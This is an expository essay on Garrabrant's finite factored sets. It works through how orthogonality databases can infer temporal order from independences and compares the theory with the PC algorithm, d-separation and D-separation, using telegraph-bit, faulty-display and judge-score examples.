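Let Ω be the set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart, which here are the four combinations of X and Y. The process behind the data may have structure that the observer cannot see, so Garrabrant looks for a model of Ω rather than a factorization of Ω itself. A model is a finite factored set together with a function f from its elements to Ω. If f sends two elements to the same outcome, the observer cannot tell them apart. Any variable on Ω also has a value at each element of the factored set, found by applying f first, so it has a history there. In their later paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call such a model a factored space model.

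Garrabrant represents the data as an orthogonality database, which is a pair of lists. One list has the triples of variables for which the first two must be orthogonal given the third, and the other has the triples for which they must not be. If the third variable has only one value, this is the same as conditioning on nothing. A model fits the database if it agrees with every entry in both lists. X is before Y according to the database if X is before Y in every model that fits.

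If any model fits, infinitely many do, because one can always add a factor that f ignores. Finding one model in which X is before Y therefore proves very little. Adding entries to the database can only rule models out, so new entries never overturn an earlier inference. But they may rule out every model, and then the definition is trivially satisfied and each variable counts as before every other. Garrabrant therefore shows that some model fits each of his two examples before he infers anything from that example.

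The fundamental theorem connects the database to probabilities. A dependence in the data is enough to show that two variables are not orthogonal. But an independence may be accidental, like that of the fair coin and the bell, so we have to assume it isn't before we record the variables as orthogonal. This assumption plays the same role as faithfulness in causal graphs.

The definition of f also assumes that every element of the factored set has an observable outcome. Garrabrant considers dropping this assumption, so that f may be undefined for some elements and a filter can keep some cases out of the data. He expects a database would then support fewer inferences.

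### The sent bit and the received bit

Garrabrant's first worked example has the same structure as X, Y and V, but without the telegraph line or the numbers. We can fill in the database for the table above by checking each pair of variables for independence. The line transmits the bit unchanged when X and Y agree, so P(V = 0) = 0.56 + 0.24 = 0.80. The probability that X = 0 and V = 0 is 0.56, which equals 0.7 × 0.8, so X and V are independent. The probability that X = 0 and Y = 0 is also 0.56, but 0.7 × 0.62 = 0.434, so X and Y are dependent. V and Y are dependent too, because the probability that both are 0 is 0.56, while 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.496.

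Of the other 12 variables on Ω, one is constant, and each of the rest has a value that picks out a single outcome. That value determines every other variable, so such a variable can't be independent of anything that varies. That leaves X and V as the only independent pair, among all 15 variables, in which both vary.

The inference uses only two entries, that X and V are orthogonal and that V is not orthogonal to itself, which means only that V varies. At least one model fits these entries: Ω with X and V as its factors and nothing hidden. For the proof, let h(X), h(V) and h(Y) be the histories of X, V and Y in an arbitrary model that fits.

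1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or in h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). All of h(X) is therefore in h(Y).
3. Exchanging X and V in the first two steps shows that all of h(V) is in h(Y) too.
4. V is not orthogonal to itself, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

The engineer can now label her table. The independence she relied on means that the line flips 0s and 1s at the same rate, 20% (0.14 / 0.70 for 0s and 0.06 / 0.30 for 1s). The error rates differ when grouped by the bit received. About 10% of the 0s received were sent as 1s (0.06 / 0.62), while about 37% of the 1s received were sent as 0s (0.14 / 0.38).

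This inference depends on the line flipping 0s and 1s equally often. If it flipped 0s a little more often, X and V would be dependent, in general no pair of variables would be independent, and we could not infer which bit came first. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an earlier method of causal discovery that also tests functions of the variables for independence, but only for two binary variables.

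### The PC algorithm on the same three bits

Garrabrant does not run the PC algorithm on his examples, so the runs in this section are separate calculations. They use the exact probabilities to determine every independence.

Given X, V and Y, the algorithm immediately deletes the edge between X and V and records the empty set for that pair. It then tests X and Y given V. Once we know whether the line flipped the bit, X determines Y, so they are dependent and the edge stays. The edge between V and Y stays for the same reason. Y is not in the set recorded for X and V, so the algorithm makes Y a collider, X → Y ← V.

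This is the same order as Garrabrant's. With V on the list, Pearl's method handles the XOR, even though Y is a function of the other two variables. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, overstates the difficulty for three bits when he presents the example as one that Pearl's models struggle with because of this determinism. The gain comes from admitting V as a variable, and an analyst who routinely added the XOR of every pair of bits would get it too.

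### A display that sometimes sticks

Garrabrant's second example adds a noisy copy of Y. Suppose the receiver has a faulty display, and let Z be the bit it shows. The display copies Y with probability 0.7, shows 0 regardless of Y with probability 0.1, and shows 1 regardless of Y with probability 0.2. Z is then 0 in 80% of cases when Y is 0, and in 10% of cases when Y is 1.

The observer sees X, Y and Z, which have eight possible outcomes, but not whether the display was stuck. Garrabrant's model has three factors, X, V and the state of the display, which give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 elements. Two of these elements have X = 0, V = 0 and Z = 0, one with the display copying and the other with it stuck, and f sends both to the same outcome. A model with only X, V and a two-valued noise factor, and nothing hidden from the observer, would not fit these numbers. The noise factor would have to split the cases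 in the same proportions whatever the values of X and V, but the split here is 80 to 20 when Y is 0 and 10 to 90 when Y is 1.

The database has six entries:

- Orthogonal: X and V; X and Z given Y; V and Z given Y.
- Not orthogonal: X and Z; V and Z; Z and itself given Y.

The probabilities agree with each of these. Z is 0 in 66% of cases when X is 0 and in 24% when X is 1. It is 0 in 59% of cases when V is 0 and in 31% when V is 1. Once we know Y, Z still varies but no longer depends on X or V.

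The PC algorithm begins well on X, V, Y and Z. It deletes the edge between X and V as before. X and Z are independent given Y, and so are V and Z, so it deletes those edges too and records {Y} for each pair. The remaining edges connect Y to X, V and Z. But X and V are both neighbours of Y and together determine its value, so the algorithm also deletes the edge between Y and Z, just as it disconnected the footprints on the wet lawn. It returns X → Y ← V with Z connected to nothing, although Z is a copy of Y that is usually right.

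Leaving V out doesn't help much. Given only X, Y and Z, the algorithm finds X and Z independent given Y and returns X – Y – Z. It keeps the display but can't orient either edge, because both chains and the fork are consistent with that independence.

The PC algorithm works here if it skips any test in which the conditioning variables determine one of the two variables being tested. It then keeps the edge between Y and Z. Y is in the set recorded for X and Z, so it is not a collider between them, and since the arrow from X points into Y, the other edge must be Y → Z. A user who knows about the determinism can thus recover the whole order from four well-chosen variables. Garrabrant's definitions do not require this exception. Under them, Y and Z are orthogonal given X and V, but this does not imply that Y and Z are unrelated.

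### Why the display comes last

In every model that fits, X comes before Y and Y comes before Z. The proof of this is longer than the earlier one, but it can be explained in terms of what changes what.

X and V are orthogonal. Neither is orthogonal to Z, so both vary. By the earlier argument, X and V are therefore both strictly before Y. Since X and V together determine Y, h(Y) is the union of h(X) and h(V).

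Next, we condition on a value of Y, say 0. X and V are then both 0 or both 1. We take one outcome of each kind, choosing two that differ only in one factor from h(X) and one from h(V). If we mix them by taking one of those two factors from each, we get an outcome with X = 0 and V = 1, or the reverse, so Y is 1. The mixing condition rules this out, so a history given Y = 0 must contain both of the two factors or neither. This holds for every such pair of factors, so the history contains all of h(Y) or none of it. The same is true given Y = 1.

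X still varies when we know Y, so its history given either value of Y is not empty and must be all of h(Y). Because X and Z are orthogonal given Y, the history of Z given either value of Y contains no factor from h(Y). Z is therefore a function of Y and of factors outside h(Y), so the factors in h(Y) can affect Z only by changing Y.

They do affect it, because X and Z are not orthogonal and so share some factor, which is in h(Y). Changing that factor can change Z, so there must be some setting of the outside factors at which changing Y changes Z. In the example, this is the setting in which the display is copying. For any other factor in h(Y), there is by definition a situation in which changing it changes Y. With the outside factors at the setting just described, that change in Y also changes Z. Every factor in h(Y) is therefore in h(Z), so Y comes before Z.

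The database requires Z to vary even when Y is known, so Z also depends on at least one factor outside h(Y). Y is therefore strictly before Z.

### Fair bits

All of this depends on the two independent bits being biased. Suppose that the sender transmits 0s and 1s equally often, and the line still flips 20% of them. The table becomes

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

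This is symmetric in X and Y, so no method could tell from it which bit came first. V is still independent of X, but it is now also independent of Y. If we entered only the first independence in the database, we would infer that X came before Y, and entering only the second would give the reverse order. If we enter both, no model fits. X and Y together determine V, so every factor in h(V) must be in h(X) or h(Y). But the two independences require that h(V) overlap neither, so h(V) would have to be empty, which is impossible because V varies.

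When Garrabrant first presented the theory, a reader objected that this can arise easily. Let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether they are older than the median. Each is true of half the population, so whatever the relation between height and age, the table has the symmetric form above and the XOR of X and Y is independent of each, but we clearly shouldn't conclude that height comes before age.

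The reply is that the method is meant for distributions in general position, with no special coincidences among the probabilities. Rohin Shah likewise calls the fair-coin case "accidental". This seems right for coins and telegraph lines, and moving the cut-off is enough to deal with the height and age case. If both cuts are at the 60th percentile instead, X is independent of the XOR only if the same people are above both cuts. But the probabilities were one half because someone chose to cut at the median. In encryption, such a choice has a purpose. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a message combined by XOR with a string of fair random bits. The encrypted text is independent of the message even though it was computed from it, which is what a cipher's designer wants. So "accidental" independences can be designed, as they are with the thermostat.

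(Garrabrant and colleagues also write that, for two fair coins, the independence of the first coin and the XOR disappears if the first coin has a 51% chance of landing 0. This is a small slip. As with the coins and the bell, it is the second coin that has to be biased.)

If both independent bits are fair, all four outcomes have probability one quarter, and X, V and Y are pairwise independent. But V and Y together determine X, so X is not independent of the pair. No factored set can reproduce this pattern, because the history of a pair of variables is the union of their separate histories, so a variable orthogonal to each of them must be orthogonal to the pair.

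The PC algorithm also fails on this distribution, as it did with the coins and the bell, and returns a graph with no edges. With Garrabrant's definitions we can at least see the failure, because no model fits the full database. But the definitions give no guidance on what to do next. We could discard two of the three independences as accidental, but whether Y, V or X came last would depend on which one we kept.

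Garrabrant considers this a major obstacle to one of his intended uses for factored sets. He helped devise logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and he hoped to infer from those probabilities which statements depend on which. He thinks Pearl's method was bound to fail at this because many statements are functions of others. Factored sets are better suited to it, but he expects the uniform distribution on four outcomes to come up constantly, at least approximately. Two unrelated statements would presumably produce it if the procedure had no evidence for or against either one.

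### Three stories about envelopes

Another objection from the same discussion grants the inference and asks what "before" means. There are ten envelopes with a number in each. Consider three stories:

- Alice looks in three envelopes, and Bob looks in all ten.
- Alice looks in three envelopes and tells Bob what she found, and he then looks in the other seven.
- Bob looks in all ten envelopes and tells Alice the contents of three.

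If the numbers are the factors, then in each story the history of what Alice knows is three of the ten numbers, and the history of what Bob knows is all ten. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's in all three stories. But information passes from her to him only in the second. In the first they have no contact, and in the third she learns everything she knows from Bob. The objector suggested that "before" is closer in meaning to "depends on fewer basic facts" than to "causes".

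That seems to be correct as a reading of the definition. It fits Filan's interview with Garrabrant, who says that a variable is only the information it carries. If Alice never makes a mistake, what she knows and what is in the three envelopes are the same variable, and it is not surprising that three numbers come before a set of ten that includes them.

If people can make mistakes, however, the factored set does distinguish these stories. Suppose that Alice and Bob sometimes misread a number or mishear each other, and that each possible slip is a further factor. When they look separately, each person's history includes slips that the other's does not, so neither person's knowledge is before the other's. When Alice reports to Bob, her misreadings affect what he believes, so his history contains all of hers and her knowledge is before his. When Bob reports to Alice, what he believes about those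 three envelopes is before what she believes about them, because she inherits his misreadings and adds her own mishearings. With this kind of noise, "before" follows the direction in which the information travelled. The order fails to track causation when copying is perfect, which is exactly the kind of deterministic case the theory was built to include.

### Blue, green, grue and bleen

Garrabrant also interprets the order as a claim about concepts. In his example, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and the colour chosen independently. The symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. The words come from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used the time at which somebody examines an object instead of the number.

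Logic alone does not support most people's feeling that colour is a real property and that grue and bleen are contrived. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "blue" as "bleen if the symbol is a 0, and grue if it is a 1", and would find our word the complicated one. Any two of colour, number and grue-or-bleen determine the third, just as any two of X, V and Y do.

Probabilities can break the tie. If 70% of the symbols are blue and 80% are 0s, their probabilities are those in the table at the start of this section, with colour as X and grue-or-bleen as Y. Colour and number are the only independent pair, so both come before grue-or-bleen. Garrabrant thinks this formalizes the idea that colour and number are more primitive and grue and bleen more derived. He also thinks being primitive in this sense is part of what makes a concept good for thinking about the world.

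On this account, which concept is more basic depends on how the symbols were produced. If a printer first picked the colour, then independently decided whether the symbol should be grue or bleen, and chose the number to suit, number would be the derived concept. If the printer tended to print 0s in blue and 1s in green, usually no two of these properties would be independent, so the theory would not rank them. If half the symbols were blue, the exception for fair bits would apply. The theory can explain why colour is a better concept than grue in some worlds, but only where the basic properties vary independently. It is an open question how many of the concepts people find natural meet that condition.

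### Can a computer do it?

Garrabrant proved both of his orderings by hand. In 2021 he did not know whether any algorithm could decide, for every database, whether a given order follows from it. To show that an order does not follow, a computer can search through models until it finds one that fits the database and lacks that order. If the order does follow, this search never ends, because there are infinitely many models to check. The search could be made finite with a size limit, based on the number of outcomes in Ω, such that every larger model gives the variables the same order in time as some model within the limit, but Garrabrant did not have one.

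Speed is a separate problem. A computer could search for proofs like the two above, but Garrabrant was unsure whether the search could be made efficient. Four outcomes have 15 partitions, so a full database must classify 3,375 ordered triples. Eight outcomes, the number in the display example, have 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion triples. The PC algorithm needs only a few tests for the same example because someone has already chosen its variables.

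Both questions still appear to be open. Garrabrant and colleagues list a way of representing variables and a theorem about independence as the main results of their 2024 paper, but they don't list a procedure for inferring order.

Garrabrant suggests that it may be possible to do without the database. The four probabilities in the first table come from only two numbers, 0.7 and 0.8, whereas an arbitrary distribution over four outcomes has three free numbers. The table therefore has to satisfy an equation, 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.14 × 0.24, which holds exactly when X and V are independent. In general, a model with n two-valued factors has n free numbers, so if there are more than n + 1 outcomes, their probabilities must satisfy some equation. For example, ten coins have 1,024 combinations. If f assigned these at random to 20 outcomes, there would probably be no informative orthogonality for a database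 to record, but the distribution would have at most ten free numbers instead of the usual 19. Such a constraint might reveal something about the factors, though Garrabrant gives no method for working out what.

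## Is d-separation a special case of independence in factored sets?

d-separation between the nodes of a causal graph is a special case of independence in factored sets, which is called orthogonality. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored set in which two nodes are orthogonal exactly when the graph d-separates them. They also claim that factored sets can represent independences that no causal graph can, even under D-separation (with a capital D), an older rule for graphs with deterministic variables. The example they give against D-separation does not work, but a slightly different one does.

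### From a graph to a factored set

The recipe creates one factor for each node and each setting of that node's parents. The factor's value is the value the node takes if its parents have that setting. To find the observed values, we start with the nodes that have no parents and follow the arrows. At each node we use only the factor that matches the parents' actual values.

Take the graph A → B, where A is 1 if a prisoner took part in the rehabilitation program and B is 1 if the police rearrested him, and leave motivation and social skills aside. A has no parents, so it gets a single factor. B gets two factors, B₀ for its value if A is 0 and B₁ for its value if A is 1. Three factors with two values each give eight elements. In the original data, a third of the prisoners took part, and the rearrest rate was 20% for participants and 50% for the others. So A, B₀ and B₁ are 1 with probabilities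 1/3, 0.5 and 0.2, and multiplying gives the last column:

| A | B₀ | B₁ | Observed B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8/30 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/30 |

Each of the four observable outcomes corresponds to two elements, which differ only in the factor that does not affect B in that case. The probabilities in the two rows with A = 1 and B = 1 add up to 2/30, or one in fifteen, which is the share of prisoners who took part and were later rearrested.

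The graph and the factored set each have three free parameters, and in general they allow the same distributions over the nodes. When some setting of the parents has probability zero, however, many distributions on the factored set produce the same distribution on the graph. For example, if nobody takes part in the program, the probabilities for B₁ affect nothing an observer could see. Garrabrant and colleagues are therefore slightly wrong to say that the distributions correspond one to one, but this doesn't affect the results below, which only need every distribution on one side to have at least one counterpart on the other.

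### Ancestors come first

One of these results is that one node is an ancestor of another if and only if it is strictly before the other in the factored set. In the example, h(A) is {A}. h(B) is {A, B₀, B₁}, because changing B₀ changes B when A is 0, changing B₁ changes B when A is 1, and changing A changes B whenever B₀ and B₁ differ. So A is strictly before B, which matches the arrow from A to B.

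The general proof uses the claim that a node's history consists of its own factors and those of all its ancestors. If A is an ancestor of B, then A's ancestors are also ancestors of B, so h(B) contains all of h(A). h(B) also contains B's own factors, which are not in h(A) because the graph has no cycles. Conversely, if h(B) contains h(A), it contains A's own factors, which are in h(B) only if A is an ancestor of B.

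Garrabrant and colleagues state the claim about histories without arguing for it, but the example shows why it holds. The factored set contains every possible response of each node to its parents, so there is always an element in which the factor in question determines its node's value and changing that value changes every later node on the path. This is true whatever the actual probabilities are. If the rearrest rate were the same for participants and non-participants, A and B would be independent, but A would still be strictly before B.

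This result doesn't give a new way to find the direction of an arrow. If we had started from B → A, B would be strictly before A, and the model would fit the prison data equally well. Garrabrant's method therefore leaves A and B unordered, as the PC algorithm does.

### Paths and histories

The corresponding result for independence is that a set of nodes d-separates two other nodes if and only if those two are orthogonal given the set. We can check this on the chain A → B → C, which adds the factors C₀ and C₁. Without conditioning, h(C) contains all five factors, so A and C are not orthogonal. Given B = 0, C takes the value of C₀, so its history is {C₀}.

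The history of A given B = 0 is {A, B₀, B₁}. If A is 0 then B₀ must be 0, and if A is 1 then B₁ must be 0, so we can't mix these three factors freely without leaving the event. The histories of A and C given B = 0 share no factors, and the same is true given B = 1. A and C are therefore orthogonal given B, which agrees with the d-separation rule that conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks it.

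The published proof doesn't compare paths with histories. It goes through probabilities in three steps:

1. Z d-separates X from Y if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the graph.
2. This is the case if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent, because both sides allow the same distributions over the nodes.
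3. By the fundamental theorem, this is the case if and only if X and Y are orthogonal given Z.

Step 1 is the classical theorem that d-separation is sound and complete. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the classical theorem follows from theirs, but using this proof to show that would be circular, because step 1 assumes the classical theorem. They mention that a more direct proof is possible, but they don't give it.

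### A translated graph keeps the graph's blind spot

The graph and the factored set match only on the graph's nodes. In the telegraph example, X is the bit sent, Y is the bit received, and V is 1 if the line flips the bit. The correct graph for the two visible bits is X → Y, which translates to the factors X, Y₀ and Y₁. V depends on all three factors, so X and V are not orthogonal, even though they are independent in the data.

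This is because the graph has separate error rates for 0s and 1s and doesn't require them to be equal. In the graph, it is a coincidence that both are 20%, and this remains true in the translation. Garrabrant's model of the same data has X and V as its factors, so it has only one error rate, and the independence is structural.

Oddly, this means that recording X and V as orthogonal rules out the factored set that comes from the correct causal graph. The inference that X came before Y therefore relies on factorizations that this recipe does not produce.

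### Six rules for irrelevance

Logicians and computer scientists have long compared notions of independence by the rules they obey. In the table below, "irrelevant" stands for statistical independence, d-separation or orthogonality, depending on the column. We can also condition every statement in a rule on the same further variable.

| Rule | Content | Statistical independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
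|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If Y is irrelevant to X, then X is irrelevant to Y. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | If Y and Z together are irrelevant to X, then so is Y alone. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | If Y and Z together are irrelevant to X, then Z is still irrelevant once we know Y. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | If Y is irrelevant to X, and Z is irrelevant once we know Y, then Y and Z together are irrelevant. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
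| Intersection | If Y is irrelevant to X once we know Z, and Z is irrelevant once we know Y, then Y and Z together are irrelevant. | No | Yes | No |
| Composition | If Y is irrelevant to X and Z is irrelevant to X, then Y and Z together are irrelevant. | No | Yes | Yes |

Orthogonality inherits the first four rules from statistical independence through the fundamental theorem, since a rule that holds in each distribution also holds for all of them at once.

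Composition fails for statistical independence in the example of the two fair coins and the bell. Orthogonality satisfies composition because the history of a pair is the union of the two histories, so no factored set can reproduce that example. Graphs have the same limitation, since an open path to a pair of nodes has to end at one of them, and d-separation therefore satisfies composition too.

D-separation satisfies the intersection rule, but orthogonality does not. *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks* (Geiger and Pearl, 1990) gives three copies of one variable as the simplest case in which the rule fails. Given any one copy, the other two carry no information about each other, yet each copy is relevant to the rest. The rule holds for statistical independence if every combination of values has positive probability. A variable and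 a function of it violate that condition because some combinations of their values are impossible.

D-separation still obeys the rule because any open path from X to the pair Y and Z must reach one of the two first. Suppose it reaches Y first. Z does not lie on the path between X and Y, so conditioning on Z cannot block that stretch, and Y is still relevant to X once we know Z. This argument assumes that knowing Z can make Y irrelevant only if Z lies between X and Y. The assumption fails if Z determines Y, because knowing Z then makes Y irrelevant wherever Z lies.

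Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from the table that orthogonality is closer to statistical independence than d-separation is, because it differs in one rule instead of two. But counting rules is a rough measure. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) report in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* that the mathematician Milan Studený had refuted the conjecture that the first four rules generate all the valid ones, and they think it unlikely that any finite list would be enough. It matters more that intersection fails in exactly the sort of case that factored sets are supposed to handle.

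### Two scores and their mean

Garrabrant and colleagues argue against causal graphs with an example that has a vector, the mean of its components, and a noisy effect of the mean. Suppose two judges each score a contestant 0 or 1, so the mean is 0, ½ or 1. The contestant then draws one of ten tickets, of which one, five or nine win, depending on the mean. The natural graph is scores → mean → result.

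Given the mean, the scores tell us nothing more about the result. Given the scores, the mean tells us nothing more about the result either, because we already know it. If some graph were a perfect map of this distribution, it would have to show both independences. By the intersection rule, it would then also have to show that the result is independent of the scores and the mean together, which is false. So no graph over these three variables is a perfect map. (The PC algorithm would leave the result connected to nothing, as it did with the faulty display.)

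A factored set whose factors are the two scores and the ticket can represent this case. Given the scores, the mean cannot vary, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to the result. Given the mean, the result depends only on the ticket, and the ticket is in neither score's history, so the result is orthogonal to each score. If the mean is ½, the scores must differ, so each score's history contains both scores. If the mean is 0 or 1, the scores cannot vary, so their histories are empty. Without conditioning, the histories of the result and the mean both contain both scores, so the result and the mean are not orthogonal.

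Garrabrant and colleagues have larger cases in mind, such as the temperature of a gas, which is a function of the kinetic energies of its particles, and the position of an object in an image, which is a function of the pixels. In research on *causal abstraction*, each level of description usually has its own causal model, and a separate mapping connects the models. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that researchers keep the levels apart because no single graph can be a perfect map of both.

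### More expressive than graphs?

They show that whenever a graph is a perfect map of a distribution, its translation into a factored set is too, but that some distributions have a perfect factored set and no perfect graph. The first part follows from the match between d-separation and orthogonality. It covers only the graph's own nodes, so it doesn't conflict with what happened to V on the telegraph line.

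For the other half, they use an example even smaller than the one with the mean. A single factor takes the values 0, 1 and 2. One variable is the factor's value, and the other is whether that value is above 0. Since the first determines the second, the second is independent of itself given the first. No graph with these two nodes can represent this, because a node is d-separated from itself only when it is in the conditioning set.

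This example depends on a convention about whether sets of variables can overlap. Pearl and colleagues define d-separation and perfect maps only for sets that do not overlap, so their definition doesn't cover whether a node is independent of itself. Under it, a graph with a single arrow between the two variables is a perfect map. The scores example is better evidence for the result because its independences are all between different variables, so the result holds under either definition.

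### Does D-separation miss the mean?

Both examples count against d-separation, which ignores determinism. In the late 1980s, Geiger, Verma and Pearl devised D-separation (with a capital D), which accounts for nodes that the user marks as deterministic, meaning that their parents fix their values. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the 1990 article on D-separation and call the rule the closest existing criterion to their own, but they say that it does not cover the example of the mean.

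The three inventors stated the definition in their 1989 paper. Z D-separates X from Y if, on every path between them, Z either blocks the path in the ordinary way or functionally determines at least one node. A set functionally determines a deterministic node if it contains or determines all of that node's parents. (A collider that is itself in Z presumably doesn't count as determined, since otherwise conditioning on a collider could never open a path.)

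The arrow from the mean to the result is the only path between them. Conditioning on the scores blocks this path, because the scores determine the mean and the mean is on the path. The scores therefore D-separate the mean from the result, and the criticism is mistaken.

Other descriptions of the rule agree. An earlier version, which Verma and Pearl (1988) called ID-separation in *Causal Networks*, also blocks a path if the conditioning set determines any node on it. Geiger and Pearl represent a deterministic variable by assuming that it is independent of all other variables, including its own effects, given its parents. Applied to the mean, this assumption is the same independence that D-separation supposedly misses.

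*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes another test for D-separation. For every deterministic node outside the conditioning set, we replace the arrows from that node to its children with arrows from its parents to those children. In this example, the replacement turns the chain into the fork mean ← scores → result, which is blocked when we know the scores.

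Garrabrant and colleagues may have looked for determined nodes only strictly between the two ends of a path. The arrow from mean to result has no nodes between its ends, so on that reading it would stay open. But the 1989 definition makes no exception for the ends.

Their two-variable example doesn't count against graphs with deterministic nodes either. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) includes a proposition that a set of nodes determines a node if and only if the node is irrelevant, given that set, to every node in the graph, including itself. D-separation is still used. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) restates it for structural causal models and proves that three of its formulations are equivalent.

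### When the function matters

D-separation does have a gap, but showing it takes a different example, which comes from none of these papers. On the telegraph line, Y is X XOR V. Suppose a clerk also records the sent bit X as W, with 90% accuracy. The graph is V → Y ← X → W, with Y marked as deterministic.

Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X by undoing the flip if there was one. The clerk's copy then adds no information about X, so X and W are independent given Y and V. D-separation does not detect this independence, because the arrow X → W is a path with no collider and neither of its ends is in the conditioning set. X has no parents, so it is not a deterministic node and the rule does not count it as determined. The graph records that X and V fix Y, but it cannot record that Y and V also fix X.

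We can change the function while keeping the graph. Let V be 1 if the line is working, and let Y be a lamp that lights only if the line is working and the sender transmits a 1. Y is still a function of X and V, but that function is now X AND V. If the line is down, the lamp is dark whatever the sender does, so X is still 1 with probability 0.3. If the clerk's copy also shows a 1, that probability rises to 0.27 / 0.34, about 79%. X and W are therefore dependent given Y and V.

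The two cases have the same arrows and marks, but the independence holds in only one of them, so no rule based only on arrows and marks can get both right. This is consistent with the theorem in the 1989 paper that D-separation is sound and complete, because the theorem concerns independences that hold whichever function of its parents Y is. D-separation correctly does not imply this independence, since it fails when the function is AND.

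To see whether a different graph could suit XOR, we can work out which edges a perfect map would have. Under D-separation, a set can separate two nodes joined by an edge only if it determines one of them. W is independent of V unconditionally, and of Y given X. The conditioning set doesn't determine either variable in either case, so W can't have an edge to V or Y. X can't have an edge to V for the same reason. Since W depends on X, there must be an edge between them.

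Since Y and V don't determine W, the graph could then separate X from W given Y and V only if it implied that Y and V determine X. X would need to be a deterministic node whose parents are all determined by Y and V. Its only possible parents are Y and W, so it would have to be a function of Y alone, which it is not. Therefore, no graph with deterministic nodes is a perfect map of this example, even with D-separation.

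In a factored set, we can take X, V and whether the clerk makes a mistake as the factors. With XOR, any values of Y and V leave only one possible value for X, so given those values X has an empty history and is orthogonal to W. With AND, X can still be 0 or 1 when Y = 0 and V = 0, so the histories of X and W both contain the factor X, and X and W are not orthogonal.

The histories also show where the independence fails. With AND, X and W are orthogonal given Y when the line is working, but not when it is down. Garrabrant can express an independence that holds for only some values of a variable because he defines histories given events. Neither d-separation nor D-separation can do this, since both treat all values of a conditioning variable alike.

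Ordinary sums and means have the same property as XOR. Anyone who knows the mean of two judges' scores and one of the scores knows the other. If the second judge tells a friend her score, and sometimes misstates it, then what the friend hears is independent of that score given the mean and the first score. This is another independence that D-separation misses. So Garrabrant and colleagues are right that means, totals and temperatures cause trouble for graphs even with D-separation. The trouble arises when we reason backwards from the whole to one of its parts, but in their own example we only reason forwards.

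### Drawing the factors as nodes

A defender of graphs might reply that a factored set is just another way to describe a graph. We can draw each factor as a node without parents and each variable as a deterministic node with an arrow from every factor in its history. The factors then serve as the noise variables in a structural causal model.

This reply is correct as long as we condition on nothing. Two variables are d-separated in such a graph exactly when no factor has arrows to both of them, which is what orthogonality means. X is before Y exactly when every parent of X is also a parent of Y. The inference about the sent and received bits needs only an unconditional orthogonality and the fact that any two of the three bits determine the third. It goes beyond d-separation only in that Garrabrant counts V as a variable and requires the order to hold in every model that fits.

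Conditioning changes this. In the graph for the judges, the factors for the two scores now have arrows straight to the result, and the arrow from the mean to the result is gone. The graph no longer shows that the scores affect the result only through the mean, so neither d-separation nor D-separation on it implies that the scores are irrelevant to the result given the mean. We could restore the arrow from the mean, but only if we already knew that it was needed. The history of the result given the mean shows the independence directly, because we compute that history from the functions. Garrabrant's proof that the faulty display comes last depends on conditional histories, so it does use something that the graph of factors lacks.

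To compute a history given an event, we need to know which elements of the factored set belong to the event, and therefore how the variables depend on the factors. To use d-separation we need only the arrows, and to use D-separation only the arrows and the marks. A doctor, for example, can draw an arrow from a drug to blood pressure without knowing the dose-response curve. Geiger and Pearl also report that an algorithm can check D-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows. The translation into a factored set, by contrast, gives a node with ten two-valued parents 1,024 factors of its own.

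## Can factored sets handle interventions and counterfactuals?

Factored sets can handle interventions and counterfactuals only in part. If we change the value of one or more factors, the factored set determines what else would change. Most other variables can take a new value in several ways, and the factored set doesn't determine which one to use. Pearl's method lets us set any variable in the graph, because it overrides the mechanism that normally produces that variable's value.

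### Changing a factor

In the telegraph example, the two factors are the bit sent (X) and whether the line flips it (V). Suppose the sender transmitted a 0, the line flipped it, and a 1 arrived. To find what would have arrived if the sender had transmitted a 1, we can use the chimera function, which builds an outcome by mixing two others. We take X from an outcome in which the sender transmits a 1, and V from the actual outcome. The line still flips the bit, so a 0 arrives.

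Garrabrant calls this counterfactual surgery. In the interview with Filan, he said that one can view a factored set as "a theory of intervention", because each outcome is a list of factor values and we can imagine changing one value without changing the others. This is also why two variables can take every combination of values without being orthogonal. For example, all four combinations of the sent bit and the received bit can occur, but the two bits aren't orthogonal, because changing the sent bit changes the received bit.

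### Variables that are too coarse

If a 0 had arrived, either the sender would have transmitted a 1 and the line would have flipped it, or the sender would have transmitted a 0 and the line would have left it unchanged. The factored set gives no reason to prefer either.

Garrabrant calls a variable without this problem *counterfactable*. A variable is counterfactable if it is the common refinement of the factors in its history, meaning that its value determines the value of each of those factors. The history of Y is {X, V}. These two factors have four combinations of values, but Y has only two values, so it can't determine both factors and is not counterfactable.

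A variable can be too coarse to settle a counterfactual even if it depends on a single factor. "The display is stuck" covers two of the three values of the faulty display's factor (stuck at 0 and stuck at 1), so it doesn't determine what the display would have shown if it had been stuck.

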